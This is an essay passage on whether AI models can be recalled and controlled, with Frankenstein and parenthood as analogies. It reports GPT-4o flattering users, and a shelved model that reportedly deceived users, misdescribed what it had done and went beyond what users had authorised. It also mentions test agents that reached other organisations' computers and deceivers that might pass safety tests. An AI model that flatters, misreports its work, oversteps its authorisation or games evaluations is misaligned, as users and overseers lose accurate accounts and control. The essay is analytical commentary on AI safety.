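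OpenAI had not intended to make the model flatter users. It trains its models with several reward signals, and in this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. The company also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

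OpenAI had partly foreseen this problem. Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but the checks required before release did not include a test for it. The update did well on the existing tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users were happy, and later called this the wrong decision.

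The recall worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, had kept the old version, and could see the problem within two days. A model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in use much longer, since users had preferred this version in the trial. OpenAI also couldn't take back any advice that people had already acted on.

Users can also make a recall harder. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to the old model and complained, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Butler had expected people to depend on machines until they could not bear to destroy them. This was a mild case of that dependence, because OpenAI could have refused to restore the model.

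### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can withdraw a model more easily still when nobody outside the company has used it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, as the successor to a model it had released on 3 September, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the new model was less lazy but fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in reporting its work to them. According to Stanciuc, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes misdescribed what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions.

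In this case the company looked for a specific fault, found it, and dropped a planned product because of it, which is more than General Motors did with leaded petrol. This also suggests that the company had learned from its experience with GPT-4o, after which it promised to treat deception and other bad behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the usual scores looked good.

The case is weaker evidence about what would happen with a more capable model. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure shows that the tests catch some deceptive models, but a better deceiver might recognise the tests and behave well enough to pass. A model can also do harm before it is released to customers, as the test models that got into other people's systems that summer did. Jain seemed to accept this when she told reporters that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

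OpenAI's pauses have been short. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra, possibly the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of worries about hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. After shelving GPT-6.1, it had a further version available by mid-November. The problems may have required only short pauses, but outsiders can't judge this without seeing the tests.

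A longer pause would need rivals to agree. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating one with other companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that they might not agree. Even if two companies would both rather pause together than race, each may do best by racing while the other pauses, and worst by pausing alone. Unless they can check on each other, both then have a reason to carry on. The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 had much less to lose. Siddiqui also mentions that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, so it may have given up less than usual by slowing down that month.

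### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Some developers publish their models' parameters, also known as weights, for anyone to download. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A fast home connection can download that in about 20 minutes. Anyone with a copy can then run the model on a suitable computer without any connection to the developer.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded such a model when the developer discovers something dangerous about it. The developer asks everyone to delete it, and each person has a 99.9% chance of doing so, which is far better than any manufacturer could expect. On average, ten copies will remain. The chance that none remains is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. One copy is enough for the model to spread again, because anyone who has it can make perfect copies for others.

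The developer can take the file off its own website and publish a corrected version, but it can't make people install it. If GPT-4o had been a model people could download, some would still be running the flattering version. As Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute, "You can't roll these things back." Owners can also train their copies further, which may remove any good behaviour the developer put in.

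A downloaded model resembles Kerr's bees in this respect, though a file ordinarily multiplies only when a person copies it. It resembles CFCs less, because CFCs slowly break down in the atmosphere and a file does not. Old models become obsolete and fall out of use, but they can still have dangerous abilities.

A model can change from one kind to the other. If a thief copies the weights from a company's servers, the company can switch off its own machines but not the thief's. A developer can reduce the risk by running a model on its own servers for some months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

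There is still a good case for publishing AI models' weights. Independent researchers can examine a downloaded model directly, and no company can take it away from the people who rely on it. People who worry mainly about a few companies having too much power may see it as an advantage that a published model can't be recalled.

### Whether AI is worse than the precedents

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI is more dangerous than the technologies people compare it with. Because engineers grow a modern AI instead of crafting it, it may end up with aims its developers never intended. Similarly, natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but we invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

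Their other main comparison is with space probes. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but conditions in space differ from those in the laboratory, and they can't repair the probe after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI has a similar point of no return. Its makers can correct their mistakes while the system is too weak to resist, but their method has to work the first time they apply it to a system strong enough to overpower them.

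The best reply is that companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learn from the failures, rather than making a single launch. OpenAI, for example, failed to catch flattery in a model in 2025 but caught deception in 2026. People also manage many things that they grow or breed without understanding how they work, such as crops and dogs. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that dogs are less intelligent than their owners, and that lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones.

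They are right that growing a mind leaves its makers with less foresight than an engineer normally has. But their conclusion that everyone would die depends on much more, including that makers learn too little from smaller failures and that every barrier outside the model also fails. Makers should not rule these out, but nothing about how neural networks are trained shows that they will happen.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean something like electricity, which transformed the world but took decades to do so, because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for no more than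 3.5% of working hours.

On this view, control depends on how much power people give a system, and they can limit that power however intelligent the system is. They can restrict what it is allowed to do, monitor it, require a person to approve its actions, and improve the defences of anything it might attack. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on making the model itself safe. They compare the task to protecting people from fraudulent emails, where a filter can catch a message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

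Their approach fits the case of the flattering GPT-4o well, since an ordinary process of complaint and correction fixed the problem within days. The breaches of 2026 are the strongest evidence against relying on slow adoption. Those agents reached other organisations' computers while their maker was still testing them, so the breaches did not depend on customers adopting them. Institutions can also manage normal technologies badly, as they did with leaded petrol.

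The two pairs of writers disagree mostly about whether people will keep getting second chances. So far, people have had them with models that run on the maker's servers. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so any second chance has to come from better defences.

### Whether the industry imposed the story

Some critics think the comparison with runaway creations benefits the people who draw it. The British science writer Philip Ball wrote *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* in October 2026, in response to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who had accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story, and that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. In his view, the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories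 about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer at University College Cork, makes a similar argument. O'Sullivan adds that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant surveillance, and that it makes AI companies look like the only ones who can protect humanity from what they are building.

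Ball has a point about expertise. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an authority on how societies respond to danger, and nobody has a record of successful predictions about human extinction. But warnings about AI are older than today's AI companies. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Wiener was warning about machines in 1960, when Samuel, who worked in the industry at IBM, said there was nothing to fear. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers.

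O'Sullivan's own evidence counts against the claim that such warnings help companies avoid regulation. He notes that the strongest obligations in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, fell on the developers of the largest models. The warnings had apparently brought those companies more rules, though the companies could still benefit if the rules kept out smaller competitors.

An AI company that warns about its own product may not be speaking against its interest, even though companies usually play down such dangers. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. The Spanish economist and former government minister Alberto Garzón notes in *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026) that AI companies' share prices have risen spectacularly while their leaders predicted doom. Profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, but the claim does need support from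 people who don't profit from it.

Garzón thinks Frankenstein's monster distracts people from the doctor who made it. He argues that an AI system acts through computers, permissions and objectives that somebody chose, and that an engineer who activates a dangerous model without limits is to blame. In his view, a small, wealthy group has always controlled AI, so the remedy is to limit that group's power.

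Garzón is right about responsibility, and stories that put all the blame on the creature make it easy to forget. But people can be responsible for something they cannot correct. The organisers of the Bravo test were responsible for fallout that they could not stop. Garzón also writes that all of an AI's internal objectives are programmed in advance, which is a fair description of Deep Blue but not of GPT-4o. OpenAI had written principles against the model flattering people, but trained it in a way that led it to flatter them.

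A few people can control the AI companies even when those companies fail to control their models. Garzón's remedy might help with both problems, since a regulator who can overrule an owner can also order the company to withdraw a model.

### Guidance from *Frankenstein*

Other writers think the novel is about the doctor. Luzzi (2026), in *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, argues that Shelley's book can help people understand and address AI. Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, argues that Victor failed by abandoning the creature after giving it life, and writes that "We are Victor now". *Frankenstein is about ChatGPT*, a paper on the future of literary study, presents the novel as a warning against thoughtlessness.

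Readers find very different lessons in the same novel, which is a difficulty for Luzzi's approach. A defender can answer that the novel raises questions that readers have to answer from other sources.

Patricca's question about what a maker does after the creature is alive is useful to ask about AI companies. OpenAI watched its new GPT-4o for two days and then acted, which Victor never did. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to Victor, because it can't see what most of the copies are doing. Neglect made Shelley's creature dangerous, but attention doesn't prevent every failure. GPT-4o became too flattering partly because OpenAI focused so much on what users liked.

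Victor is also a poor model of an AI company because he had no investors, customers or competitors to consider when he destroyed his second creature. Čapek's managers, who kept selling robots because people kept buying them, are a better comparison.

### Children who surpass their parents

Parenthood is the most reassuring precedent, because children often surpass their parents and civilisation has survived. But it is a poor guide to how AI will improve and whether people can control it.

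Children surpass their parents partly by chance. If an ability is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.5 between parent and child, an average parent's child has an even chance of doing better than the parent. The child of a parent two standard deviations above average will on average be only one above, and has about a 12% chance of doing better. So a family of geniuses doesn't usually produce greater geniuses in each generation. AI developers, by contrast, keep what worked in the last model and build on it.

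Parents can't predict much about a particular child, but they know a great deal about children in general, because billions of people have grown up before. They can expect a child to need sleep, want company and take years to become strong, and a teenager's bad temper doesn't surprise them. People have no comparable record to draw on when they create a new kind of AI model. Training on human writing gives the model some human habits, but emergent misalignment still surprised specialists.

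Parents have years to correct mistakes while a child is still weak, and each child is only one person. A company can train a model in months and run thousands of copies at once, all with the same faults. If a grown child turns violent, other adults of similar strength can usually stop them. People may not be able to stop a machine that is better than all of them at the relevant tasks, though other machines might help.

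Good parents expect to lose control of their children and raise them to make independent decisions. Most would worry if an adult son or daughter still needed their permission for everything. AI companies, by contrast, promise customers and governments that they will still be able to correct or stop a system after it becomes more capable than they are. Parents have rarely tried to keep that kind of control over their children, and those who have tried have not usually succeeded.
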